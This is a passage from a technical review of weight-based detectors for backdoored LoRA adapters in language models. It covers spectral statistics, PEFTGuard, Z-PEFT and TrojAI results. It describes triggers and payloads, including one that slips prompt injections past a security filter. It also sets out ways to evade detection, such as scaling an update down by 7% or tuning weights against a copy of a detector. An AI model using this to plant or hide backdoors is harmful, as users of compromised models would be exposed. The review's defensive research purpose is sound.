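Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the base matrix and the update. The other two numbers measure how strongly the base model favours the payload on a triggered input, and how strongly the update favours the correct answer after subtracting its response to the trigger. They found that $\sigma_{\Delta}$ is far smaller than $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ in every layer, so the required scaling is large.

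These measurements cover only clean updates, so they can't show that backdoored updates are more concentrated. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe the work as showing that backdoor tasks create distinct geometric signatures in the weights, which goes well beyond what it shows. The work does show that any detector that examines only the adapter can miss a backdoor in the base model, because the backdoor can still work with a clean adapter.

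The other work they cite is the origin of the phrase "spectral signature". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, wanted to find poisoned images in a training set. They train a network on the suspect data and record its activations in a late layer for every image with a given label. They then subtract the average and find the direction $v$ in which these activations vary most. Each image gets the score

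$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its activation vector and $\hat{R}$ is the average. They delete the images with the highest scores and train again. This works when the trigger shifts the activations of all the poisoned images in the same direction. In one test, they added backdoored aeroplanes labelled as birds to the real bird pictures. The largest singular value of the bird activations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

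The method requires running the model on every training example, and someone who downloads an adapter doesn't have the training data. How well it works also depends on the attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which the method flagged 135 of 800 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned, but in most cases none of the flagged images were poisoned. Recent work on models of program code, such as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), still applies the method to activations. The signature could plausibly appear in weights too, because training examples that share a direction in a layer's input push that layer's weights in related ways, but Tran and colleagues did not look for it there.

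### Five statistics

Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of an update, and let $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ be each one's share of the sum. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute:

- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$;
- the Frobenius norm, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, which is the overall size of the update;
- the concentration, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_i \sigma_i$;
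- the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when a few singular values dominate and high when they are all similar;
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far from the average.

Two updates whose singular values both add up to 10 show the difference between a concentrated and an even spectrum:

| Statistic | (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
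|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 8 | 2.5 |
| Frobenius norm | 8.09 | 5 |
| Concentration | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 1.39 |

For the first update, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy is $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 - 2(0.05 \ln 0.05) = 0.71$. For the second, the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, the highest possible with four singular values.

The first two statistics measure size, and the other three measure shape. If we multiply an update by ten, its largest singular value and Frobenius norm grow tenfold, while its concentration, entropy and kurtosis stay the same.

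Kurtosis differs from the other four because the singular values don't determine it. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

both have singular values of 2 and 0, but the kurtosis of the first is 2.33 and that of the second is 1. So high kurtosis isn't evidence that an update uses few singular directions.

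### From an adapter file to a score

The adapters in the study change only the four attention projections in layer 21. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues added the four updates and computed the five statistics of the sum. Adding them can destroy information. If one update were the exact opposite of another, the two would cancel and the sum would contain no trace of either. In the April version, they compute the statistics for each projection separately, which gives 20 features per adapter. They get the singular values through QR decomposition, as W2T does.

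The next step is to put the features on a common scale. In the February version, they subtract the average over a bank of clean adapters and divide by the standard deviation. A feature value of 2 then means two standard deviations above a typical clean adapter. Logistic regression combines the features into a probability,

$$P(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} z + b)}},$$

where $z$ is the list of features, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled adapters.

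Finally, the February rule sets the detector's cut-off from the calibration data. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters do not overlap, the cut-off is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one. If they do overlap, the cut-off is the value that gives the largest difference between the share of backdoored adapters caught and the share of clean ones flagged.

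### Results on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The February collection has 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters of rank 16 for Llama-3.2-3B. An adapter is poisoned if its training data included examples that pair the trigger with the payload. The clean adapters were trained on eight common datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics and reading questions. Half of the poisoned adapters have a rare token as the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give the example of "cf", which makes the model output "HACKED". The other half have a contextual trigger, which is a specific phrase or pattern. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 3% or 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data.

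The February detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones in the test set, an accuracy of 97%. The false positive rate was therefore 2%, although the paper gives it as under 2%. The paper describes all 500 adapters as divided between training and validation, so it isn't clear how separate the test adapters were from those sets.

The numbers in the February version's worked example also can't all describe a single update. The example lists a largest singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92 for one poisoned adapter, so the singular values must add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can never exceed that sum, but the example lists it as 12.3. The numbers may only have been meant as an illustration.

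The February classifier gave kurtosis a weight of 0.452, concentration 0.353, the Frobenius norm 0.097, the largest singular value 0.056 and entropy 0.042. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take this as confirmation that backdoors concentrate the update. The weights support that claim less than they appear to, because the largest is on kurtosis rather than concentration. Weights are also a poor guide to importance when features overlap. Entropy and concentration measure nearly the same thing, so the classifier could give one a large weight and the other almost none.

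In the April version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each family, and it made no mistakes. They also measured how well each of the 20 features alone separates clean from poisoned adapters. Some had high AUROCs, but none was the best in all three families, so they kept all 20. A perfect score on 100 adapters doesn't rule out a false positive rate high enough to matter in a large repository.

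These adapters change only layer 21, so the detector examines the only layer where the backdoor can be. Adapters often change many layers, in which case a backdoor could be outside layer 21 or spread across several layers.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose layer 21 after comparing several layers and ranks. Their separability score runs from 0 to 1 and averages four measurements, each rescaled to its range across the comparison. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less, with layer 21 scoring 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. This suggests that late layers are better places to look, but only one of the four measurements uses the weights. The others use probes and activation distributions, so the score mostly measures how visible the backdoor is when the model runs.

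### Reading the payload from the strongest direction

If a backdoor dominates an update, the update's strongest output direction should point towards the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues checked this for the output projection of the Llama adapters. They converted the strongest singular direction into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then recorded the rank of the highest-scoring token related to "HACK", or 21 if there was none in the top 20.

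| Poisoned share of training data | Average rank of first "HACK" token |
|---|---|
| 0% (clean adapters) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

This is the study's best evidence for the concentration hypothesis, because it connects the strongest direction with the content of the backdoor, and the connection gets stronger with more poisoning. But the person checking has to know which word to look for, and at 1% poisoning the word is usually missing.

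The detector nevertheless classified every poisoned adapter in the April test correctly. If the test set included adapters with a 1% poisoning rate, as the earlier collection did, the detector must have used something other than a leading direction that points at the payload. That could be a subtler effect of the backdoor or some other difference between how the clean and poisoned adapters were trained. The February version lists the datasets behind the clean adapters but describes the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so it doesn't rule out such a training difference.

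### A detector based on size

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a different signal. The study's adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a security filter that labels a prompt INJECTION if it is an attempt to hijack a model and BENIGN otherwise. The trigger is the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. The backdoor is meant to make the filter answer BENIGN when this phrase appears before a malicious prompt, so that an attacker who knows the phrase can get past the filter.

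Lelle compared four clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones. All had a rank of 16 and were trained for 200 steps at the same learning rate on the same 546 examples, with 15 to 24 poisoned examples added for the poisoned adapters. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on average with 15 poisoned examples and 94% with 24. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

These adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in all. For each matrix, Lelle divides the Frobenius norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries:

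$$n_m = \frac{\lVert B_m A_m \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}.$$

The value $n_m$ is the typical size of an entry in matrix $m$, so large and small matrices can be compared. The detector's score is the standard deviation of the 196 values of $n_m$, which is high when training changed some matrices much more than others. Computing the score takes less than a second on a single processor core.

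The score separated the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. If the score were unrelated to poisoning, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest scores only about one time in 46,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though Lelle chose the score as the best of 19 statistics.

The margin is narrow, though. The clean scores run from $1.024 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.052 \times 10^{-4}$, and the poisoned scores start at $1.062 \times 10^{-4}$. By these figures, the gap is about a third of the spread of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to that spread. A fifth clean adapter could easily score above the cut-off.

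The score may also be detecting poisoned training data rather than a working backdoor. Lelle trained three more adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded between 0% and 1.7% of the time, the same as for a clean adapter. Yet the adapters scored $1.060$, $1.101$ and $1.113 \times 10^{-4}$, all above the clean range, and the last two scored higher than the average adapter with 20 poisoned examples. This is possibly because the poisoned examples contradict the rest of the data, so the model has to change its weights more to fit them. Lelle's cohort has no adapter trained on the trigger phrase with correct labels, which would be a useful control, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

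### Pairing the weights with a behavioural test

Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It puts 21 phrases in front of known malicious prompts and records how often each phrase makes the filter answer BENIGN. With a clean adapter, none of the phrases should work. The detector computes two scores from these success rates. The first is the best phrase's rate minus the average over all phrases, and the second is that average.

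This works if one of the phrases resembles the trigger. When the set left out the trigger but included five other RFC references, both scores perfectly separated the 34 adapters into poisoned and clean. After Lelle removed every RFC reference, the first score caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the second caught 26, at cut-offs that flagged no clean adapter. The weight statistic caught all six adapters that one or both scores missed.

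Lelle therefore suggests flagging an adapter if either the weight statistic or the behavioural score is above its cut-off, and reports perfect separation whatever phrases are in the set. However, when the set has no RFC references, the published cut-offs would flag one clean adapter, because its behavioural score is 0.028 and the cut-off is 0.025. A separate cut-off for that set of phrases would fix this. Lelle also chose the cut-offs on the same 34 adapters used to evaluate the rule, so the result needs to be tested on new ones.

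The weight statistic failed on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B. Its AUROC for four clean and 19 poisoned adapters was 0.645, and none of the other 18 statistics reached 0.70. The main cause was variation from the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Poisoning raised the average score by $0.53 \times 10^{-6}$, while the standard deviation among clean adapters was $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$. On Llama 3.2 1B the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.556, but the average norm separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. That is weak evidence, because an unrelated statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics.

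Even on the original model, each rank needs its own cut-off. The statistic could perfectly separate poisoned from clean adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the cut-off for rank 16 missed all the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. Setting the cut-off therefore requires clean adapters of the same rank as the adapter being tested.

The behavioural test transferred better. Its original cut-off correctly classified all seven adapters Lelle tried on the 7B model and all four on Llama. It worked less well on a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When no phrase in the set resembled this trigger, the first score was between 0.019 and 0.031 for the poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it did not separate them. Pairing the two detectors makes sense because the weight statistic depends on the base model and the behavioural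 test depends on the choice of phrases. On the 7B model, however, the pair did no better than the behavioural test alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

Lelle's best signal is the size of the updates, which had little weight in the February detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Lelle reports that measures of spectral concentration were near chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64, but the average entropy of the feed-forward updates had an AUROC of 0.917 and was lower in poisoned adapters, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. Lelle's claim that the hypothesis is decisively rejected is therefore too strong. In Lelle's adapters, concentration seems to be present but less reliable as a signal than size.

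The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices changed | Four attention matrices in layer 21 | Seven matrices in each of 28 layers |
| Clean adapters | Trained on several datasets | Trained on one dataset with four seeds |
| Payload | A word such as "HACKED" | One of the task's two normal answers |
| Use of the matrices | Separate statistics for each one | Summaries over groups of matrices |

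The training recipe probably explains much of this. In Lelle's study, the clean and poisoned adapters have nearly identical data and the same number of steps. The average update in each type of matrix is only 0.4% to 2.9% larger in the poisoned adapters, which is visible because little else varies. When clean adapters come from eight datasets, the size of their updates will differ for many harmless reasons, which would hide a 3% difference. Shape statistics don't depend on overall size, so they may work better in a mixed collection.

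The backdoor's location matters too. Lelle's size differences were largest in the feed-forward matrices, which the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave unchanged. To test whether these matrices cause the behaviour, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced some of its activations with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for the attention value projection never brought it below 47%. An adapter that can change only attention has to implement the backdoor differently, and one limited to a single layer has to fit all of it into four matrices. That could easily make the update more concentrated.

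The payload may also contribute. A model that normally gives long answers has to learn something new to output "HACKED". Lelle's filter already has a direction for BENIGN, because half of its task is to give that answer, and the backdoor can reuse that direction instead of adding one. The clean task is also a simple choice between two labels, so the clean updates may already be concentrated.

Finally, averaging across matrices can hide a rise in concentration that occurs in only a few of them. If a backdoor raised the concentration by 0.2 in 10 of Lelle's 196 matrices, the average would rise by only about 0.01. Separate features for each matrix could still reveal the change.

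Lelle did not vary the choice of adapted matrices or the length of training, so we can't say which of these explanations matters most. A good start would be to compute both sets of statistics on one collection of clean and poisoned adapters that share their data and settings.

### New base models and informed attackers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that one of the two main limits of their detector is that each new model family needs its own labelled adapters to set the scaling and the cut-off. They compared 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, using the five statistics averaged over each adapter's matrices. These statistics depended more on the model family than on poisoning. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model and −0.154 between adapters for different models. Poisoning shifted the statistics within each family, but the poisoned adapters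 did not all fall in one region. The February version adds that the clean reference adapters must resemble the ones to be screened, and that some of the reference adapters might secretly be backdoored. The detector also did badly on another group's collection, which the next section covers.

The second limit is that the attacker in these tests doesn't know about the detector. Someone who does could train the adapter with a penalty on concentration, so that the backdoor spreads over more directions or projections. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect this to make the backdoor less effective, but they did not test it. The backdoor might lose little effectiveness, because an attacker could give the update extra strong components whose input directions almost never occur in real text. These would raise the entropy and hardly affect the model's outputs.

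Lelle's statistic looks even easier to evade. Multiplying an update by a constant multiplies the score by the same constant. The highest score among the 30 poisoned adapters was $1.119 \times 10^{-4}$, so shrinking that adapter's update by 7% would lower its score to $1.041 \times 10^{-4}$, inside the clean range. The backdoor would probably still work, although Lelle did not try this.

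## PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and attacks absent from training

Someone who uploads a backdoored adapter can use an attack that a detector's developers didn't anticipate. A detector trained on labelled examples therefore needs an unseen-attack test, which uses a kind of backdoor absent from its training data. Researchers have run such tests on PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, two detectors built for adapters, and on the five-statistic detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. All three are classifiers trained on many labelled models, an approach older than LoRA.

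### Classifiers of whole networks

Many papers on this subject call a backdoor a trojan. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted to tell trojaned networks from clean ones without knowing the attack. Defenders rarely have a collection of other people's trojaned networks, so the researchers trained their own for the same task as the suspect network. They then trained a classifier on these networks, some of which were clean and others of which had backdoors with randomly drawn settings to cover a wide variety of attacks. For images, the triggers were compact patches of random shape, size and transparency. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) contrasts this with a similar method whose training triggers were all squares with a fixed pattern. Training such a classifier takes a lot of computation,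 but checking a new network with it is fast.

This method runs the suspect network on ten inputs and gives only the outputs to a classifier. Training adjusts the inputs and the classifier together to make the outputs as informative as possible. Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.97 across image, speech, text and tabular tasks, and good results on attacks outside the random distribution they used for training. But when Sun and colleagues tried the method on adapters, its AUROC was 0.937 for a sentiment classifier and only 0.510 for Llama-2-7B adapters with a backdoor that produces toxic text. Ten inputs probably cover too little of what a model that writes free text can do.

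In 2019 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI to work on detecting backdoors, also called trojans. In a series of competitive rounds, research teams trained detectors on labelled networks, and the organisers scored the detectors on networks the teams had not seen. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with a reference set. It does much worse on large, complex architectures, where the trace of a trojan becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the trojan, needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach. Methods developed for one domain, such as images, took a lot of work to adapt to another. The programme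 also found that ordinary training can leave a network with exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted, so even a network correctly labelled "clean" may not be safe.

One of the TrojAI teams showed how far a very simple weight-based detector could get. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat every weight of a network as a feature and fit a logistic regression. If the networks share a base model, they first subtract it, which leaves the weight update. They divide each tensor (a matrix or other array of weights) by its standard deviation, keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned networks on their own, and then score each remaining weight $k$ by

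$$s_k = \lvert \text{AUROC}_k - 0.5 \rvert,$$

where $\text{AUROC}_k$ is the AUROC of a detector that uses only that weight. The logistic regression gets the 1,000 weights with the highest scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the update, so this detector can't use the signal that Lelle found. Huster and colleagues expected trojaned networks to have larger weights, because a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction. But in an image-classification round from September 2022, the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped too much to separate the two on their own. A classifier that took the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time.

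The linear detector had AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00 on five TrojAI rounds, covering image recognition, object detection, question answering and reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.52 on a sixth, round 13, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. The only method to get above 0.8 in that round used a form of trigger inversion.

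Weight-based detectors can sometimes detect backdoors with a trigger that was absent from their training. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. Detectors trained on one trigger and tested on the other had AUROCs between 0.83 and 1.00 when the weights in each tensor were sorted by value, but only between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting. These networks started from random weights, so their hidden units were in arbitrary order and the weight at a given position meant something different in each network. Sorting usually made detection slightly worse for networks fine-tuned from a common base model, because their weights are already comparable by position. Adapters for one base model are also comparable in this way, which makes detection easier.

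The method needs about 50 training networks for each architecture. Huster and colleagues suspect that trojans are easier to hide in networks with a lot of spare capacity. On question answering, their detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex language models. If they are right, trojans could be harder to detect in models with billions of weights. An adapter's low rank limits its capacity, which may help explain why backdoors in adapters have been easier to detect.

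PEFTGuard takes every entry of the weight updates as input, while Z-PEFT uses summaries. It was already unclear in TrojAI how much detail a detector should keep. Another team reduced each layer to histograms of its weights and eigenvalues and got an AUROC of 0.68 on the September 2022 image round, where the linear detector got 0.99. In a cybersecurity round with much smaller networks, the same team got 0.67 with histograms and 0.80 with a network that took the raw weights as input.

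### PEFTGuard

PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. PEFTGuard multiplies out the factors of each query and value update and stacks the resulting matrices. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives

$$2 \times 32 = 64 \text{ matrices of } 4096 \times 4096 \text{ entries},$$

or about 1.07 billion numbers for one adapter. Multiplying out makes the input independent of the choice of factors, as in W2T, and gives it the same shape at every rank.

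A convolutional layer, which applies small learned filters across the stack, shrinks this input, and fully connected layers then classify the adapter as "clean" or "backdoored". Each position in the stack refers to the same part of the base model in every adapter, although neighbouring weights aren't related in the way that neighbouring pixels are. Sun and colleagues also tested simpler ways to shrink the input. Replacing the convolution with average pooling reduced accuracy on one set of adapters from 98% to 50%, apparently because averaging removes the details that reveal a backdoor. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region, gave 89%.

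### PADBench

To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters. Their inventory lists 5,900 clean adapters and 7,400 backdoored ones, with 9,300 of the total made for Llama-2-7B. The rest are for eight other base models, including Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Flan-T5-XL and RoBERTa, as well as an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures.

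The attacks on language models use six kinds of trigger:

| Attack | Trigger | Task |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word, such as "cf" or "mn" | Film reviews, news topics |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | Film reviews, news topics, reading questions |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure | Film reviews, news topics |
| StyleBkd | Biblical style | Film reviews, news topics |
| Alpaca | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | General instructions |
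| Hard | A sentence containing "Manchester United" | General instructions |

Syntactic and StyleBkd use a program to rewrite the whole text, so there is no single string to look for. The payload depends on the task. Triggered film reviews get the label "positive", triggered news items get "World", triggered reading questions get the answer "idiot", and the two instruction attacks make the model produce toxic text. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the training data in every case.

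Most of the adapters change the query and value projections. A few sets change a single projection, the query and key projections, or all four attention projections. Other sets cover ranks from 8 to 2048 and four variants of LoRA. QLoRA compresses the frozen base model to save memory, LoRA+ trains $B$ faster than $A$, DoRA treats the length and direction of weight vectors separately, and AdaLoRA changes the rank of each update during training.

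PADBench labels an adapter as backdoored if its training data contained the attack, whether or not the attack works. On film reviews and news, the triggers succeed 93% to 99.8% of the time on average, but in the AdaLoRA set, the trigger produces toxic text only 11% of the time. Sun and colleagues keep such weak backdoors because a model that occasionally produces harmful text is still a risk.

### What PEFTGuard can detect

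When the training and test adapters came from the same set, PEFTGuard was at least 98% accurate for every attack and base model that Sun and colleagues tried. It doesn't need a training set as large as PADBench, since 100 adapters were enough for 97% accuracy on the Hard attack. A detector trained on rank-256 adapters also had an AUROC of at least 0.995 at each of eight other ranks.

Attacks absent from training are harder to detect. Sun and colleagues trained one detector on each of the four attacks on news adapters and tested it on the other three. AUROC averaged 0.815 over these twelve tests and ranged from 0.662 to 0.986. Accuracy was much worse, between 50% and 64% in eleven of the twelve tests, although half of those tests had AUROCs above 0.8. The detectors often ranked the new backdoored adapters above the clean ones, but their cut-offs were in the wrong place. For example, the detector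 trained on StyleBkd had an AUROC of 0.849 on Syntactic but an accuracy of exactly 50%, which it could have got by giving every adapter the same answer.

Sun and colleagues improved detection of attacks absent from training by training on three attacks at once and changing the training procedure in two ways. They used a contrastive loss, which makes the classifier's internal representations of adapters similar when the labels match and pushes them apart when the labels differ. They then trained three classifiers and averaged their parameters. This gave accuracies between 90% and 95% on the attack they had left out. With Syntactic left out, accuracy was 68% with the contrastive loss alone, 74% with averaging alone and 91% with both. But they made these comparisons on the left-out attack, so they may have chosen a procedure that happens to suit it.

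Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about PEFTGuard and can train a copy of it to practise on. Adding random noise to the adapter never got it past the detector, but adjusting its weights to fool the copy did. In one setting, about two thirds of the adapters escaped detection, while accuracy on ordinary film reviews stayed at 97% and the trigger still worked 79% of the time. That is less damage than Sun and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the attack significantly degrades the model.

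### Z-PEFT: a spectrum for every attention head

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, suspect that a detector given every weight will learn details of particular attacks and triggers that won't help it detect new ones. Their detector uses only spectral statistics, but many more than the five-statistic detector does.

The attention step in a transformer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each drawing its own kind of information from the text. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, and each one uses its own block of rows in the query and value projections. Z-PEFT takes the rows $B_h$ of $B$ that belong to head $h$ and computes the singular values of that head's update:

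$$\Delta W_h = B_h A.$$

It gets them through QR decomposition, as W2T does.

A change in one head is easy to miss in the spectrum of the whole projection. Suppose each of the 32 heads has an update with two singular values of 1, and no two heads use overlapping input directions. The whole projection then has 64 singular values of 1 and an entropy of 4.16. If a backdoor raises one of these values to 3, the entropy of the whole projection falls only from 4.16 to 4.14, but the entropy of the affected head falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

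Z-PEFT describes each head's spectrum with 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values. The others are the sum of the singular values, the Frobenius norm and its square, the entropy, the concentration, the kurtosis of the singular values, and two measures of how many directions the update effectively uses:

$$r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad r_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}.$$

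Here $H$ is the entropy. Both measures are 4 when there are four equal singular values and 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Several of the 16 numbers can be computed from the others, but this redundancy is useful because the final classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and can't square, divide or exponentiate them.

Z-PEFT replaces the $128 \times 4096 = 524{,}288$ entries in one head's share of a projection with these 16 numbers. It does this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, for every head in every layer. A Llama-2-7B adapter therefore has $32 \times 32 \times 3 \times 16 = 49{,}152$ features, about 1/21,845 of PEFTGuard's input. All of these features come from singular values, so they don't include the directions of the updates.

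The smaller input saves a lot of time. In one test on news adapters, training took 31 minutes, including computing the features. Checking the test adapters took about 14 minutes, compared with 1.2 hours for PEFTGuard. The five-statistic detector was even faster, training in less than a minute and a half.

Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9986 on new adapters of the kinds it was trained on, across a mixture of tasks, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants. Pitzalis and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributed to its decisions. Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures mattered most, while norms and individual singular values generally mattered less. This supports the idea that the shape of the spectrum is more useful than its size in a mixed collection, although it doesn't show that backdoors cause the differences in shape. The contributions were spread over many heads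 and layers, and no single location dominated, though the value projections of layers 20 and 26 had the most influence.

### The unseen-attack tests

Pitzalis and colleagues first repeated the test in which a detector is trained on one of the four news attacks and tested on the other three. The average AUROC was 0.872 for Z-PEFT, 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for the five-statistic detector. Their table of individual results seems to swap the training and test attacks for PEFTGuard. This doesn't affect the averages, and Z-PEFT scores higher in eight of the twelve tests whether or not the swap is corrected.

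They then trained each detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the AUROCs, along with those Sun and colleagues had already reported for PEFTGuard with their improved training procedure.

| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, run by Pitzalis and colleagues | PEFTGuard, run by Sun and colleagues | Five-statistic detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
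| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Training Z-PEFT on three attacks worked about as well as training it on whichever single attack transferred best, which would have averaged 0.945. This is useful because someone screening an unknown adapter can't know which single attack to train on.

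These tests change only the backdoored adapters. PADBench uses the same pool of 250 clean news adapters for all four attacks, so the detector has already been trained on clean adapters like those in the test. The results therefore don't measure how often a detector would flag a harmless adapter unlike those it was trained on.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tried a wider mixture, with several tasks, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants in the training data. When they left out each of the four news attacks in turn, Z-PEFT's AUROC on the missing attack was between 0.878 and 0.998. When they left out the Alpaca attack, the AUROC was only 0.635, although the training data included the Hard attack, which also makes the model produce toxic text. With Alpaca adapters in the training data, the AUROC on new ones was 1.000. So the weights contain a clear signal of this attack, but Z-PEFT couldn't learn it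 from the other attacks.

More varied training data can also make a detector worse on some adapters. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9999 on Hard adapters of rank 256 when trained only on Hard adapters of other ranks, but 0.887 when trained on the wide mixture without rank 256.

### When a detector gets the order backwards

Pitzalis and colleagues left one fine-tuning method out of training at a time and tested Z-PEFT on it. Z-PEFT transferred almost perfectly to LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but its AUROC on AdaLoRA was 0.263, far worse than chance.

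An AUROC below 0.5 means that clean adapters tend to score higher than backdoored ones. If two backdoored adapters score 0.2 and 0.5 and two clean ones score 0.4 and 0.9, only one of the four pairs is in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.25. A value slightly below 0.5 may be chance, but with PADBench's 250 clean and 250 backdoored AdaLoRA adapters, random scores would nearly always give an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. Z-PEFT had learned something that separates the two groups, but it tends to give clean AdaLoRA adapters the higher scores.

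Pitzalis and colleagues report an accuracy of 28.8%, which is worse than guessing, with a cut-off that flags as many adapters as there are backdoored ones. If the test used all 500 AdaLoRA adapters, 178 of the 250 flagged adapters were clean, and the detector missed 178 of the 250 backdoored ones.

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on LoRA adapters and got an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters, which means that practically every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would have given an almost perfect detector, but someone would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover this, and could then train on them instead. PEFTGuard classified AdaLoRA adapters perfectly once they were in its training data.

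Both teams suspect that the cause is how AdaLoRA trains. It stores each update in a form like a singular value decomposition and gives more rank to the matrices it scores as more important, which affects the spectrum. Low rank can't be the whole explanation, because the AdaLoRA and LoRA+ adapters both have rank 8, and both detectors did well on LoRA+. The weakness of the backdoor may also contribute, since the trigger rarely works in the AdaLoRA adapters. Detectors trained on these adapters still separate poisoned from clean ones perfectly, so they may be detecting traces of the poisoned training data rather than a working backdoor, as Lelle's statistic appeared to do.

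### How fair the comparison is

Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours. Each adapter takes up about 4 GiB in PEFTGuard's format, so holding all 850 training adapters in memory would have required 3.3 TiB, and the team's machines had about 120 GiB. They had to reload the adapters from disk throughout training, and PEFTGuard completed almost three passes through them before the time limit. Its low average of 0.840 may therefore reflect too little training. The time limit doesn't seem to affect the tests with a single training attack, where PEFTGuard's results are the same as those Sun and colleagues had published.

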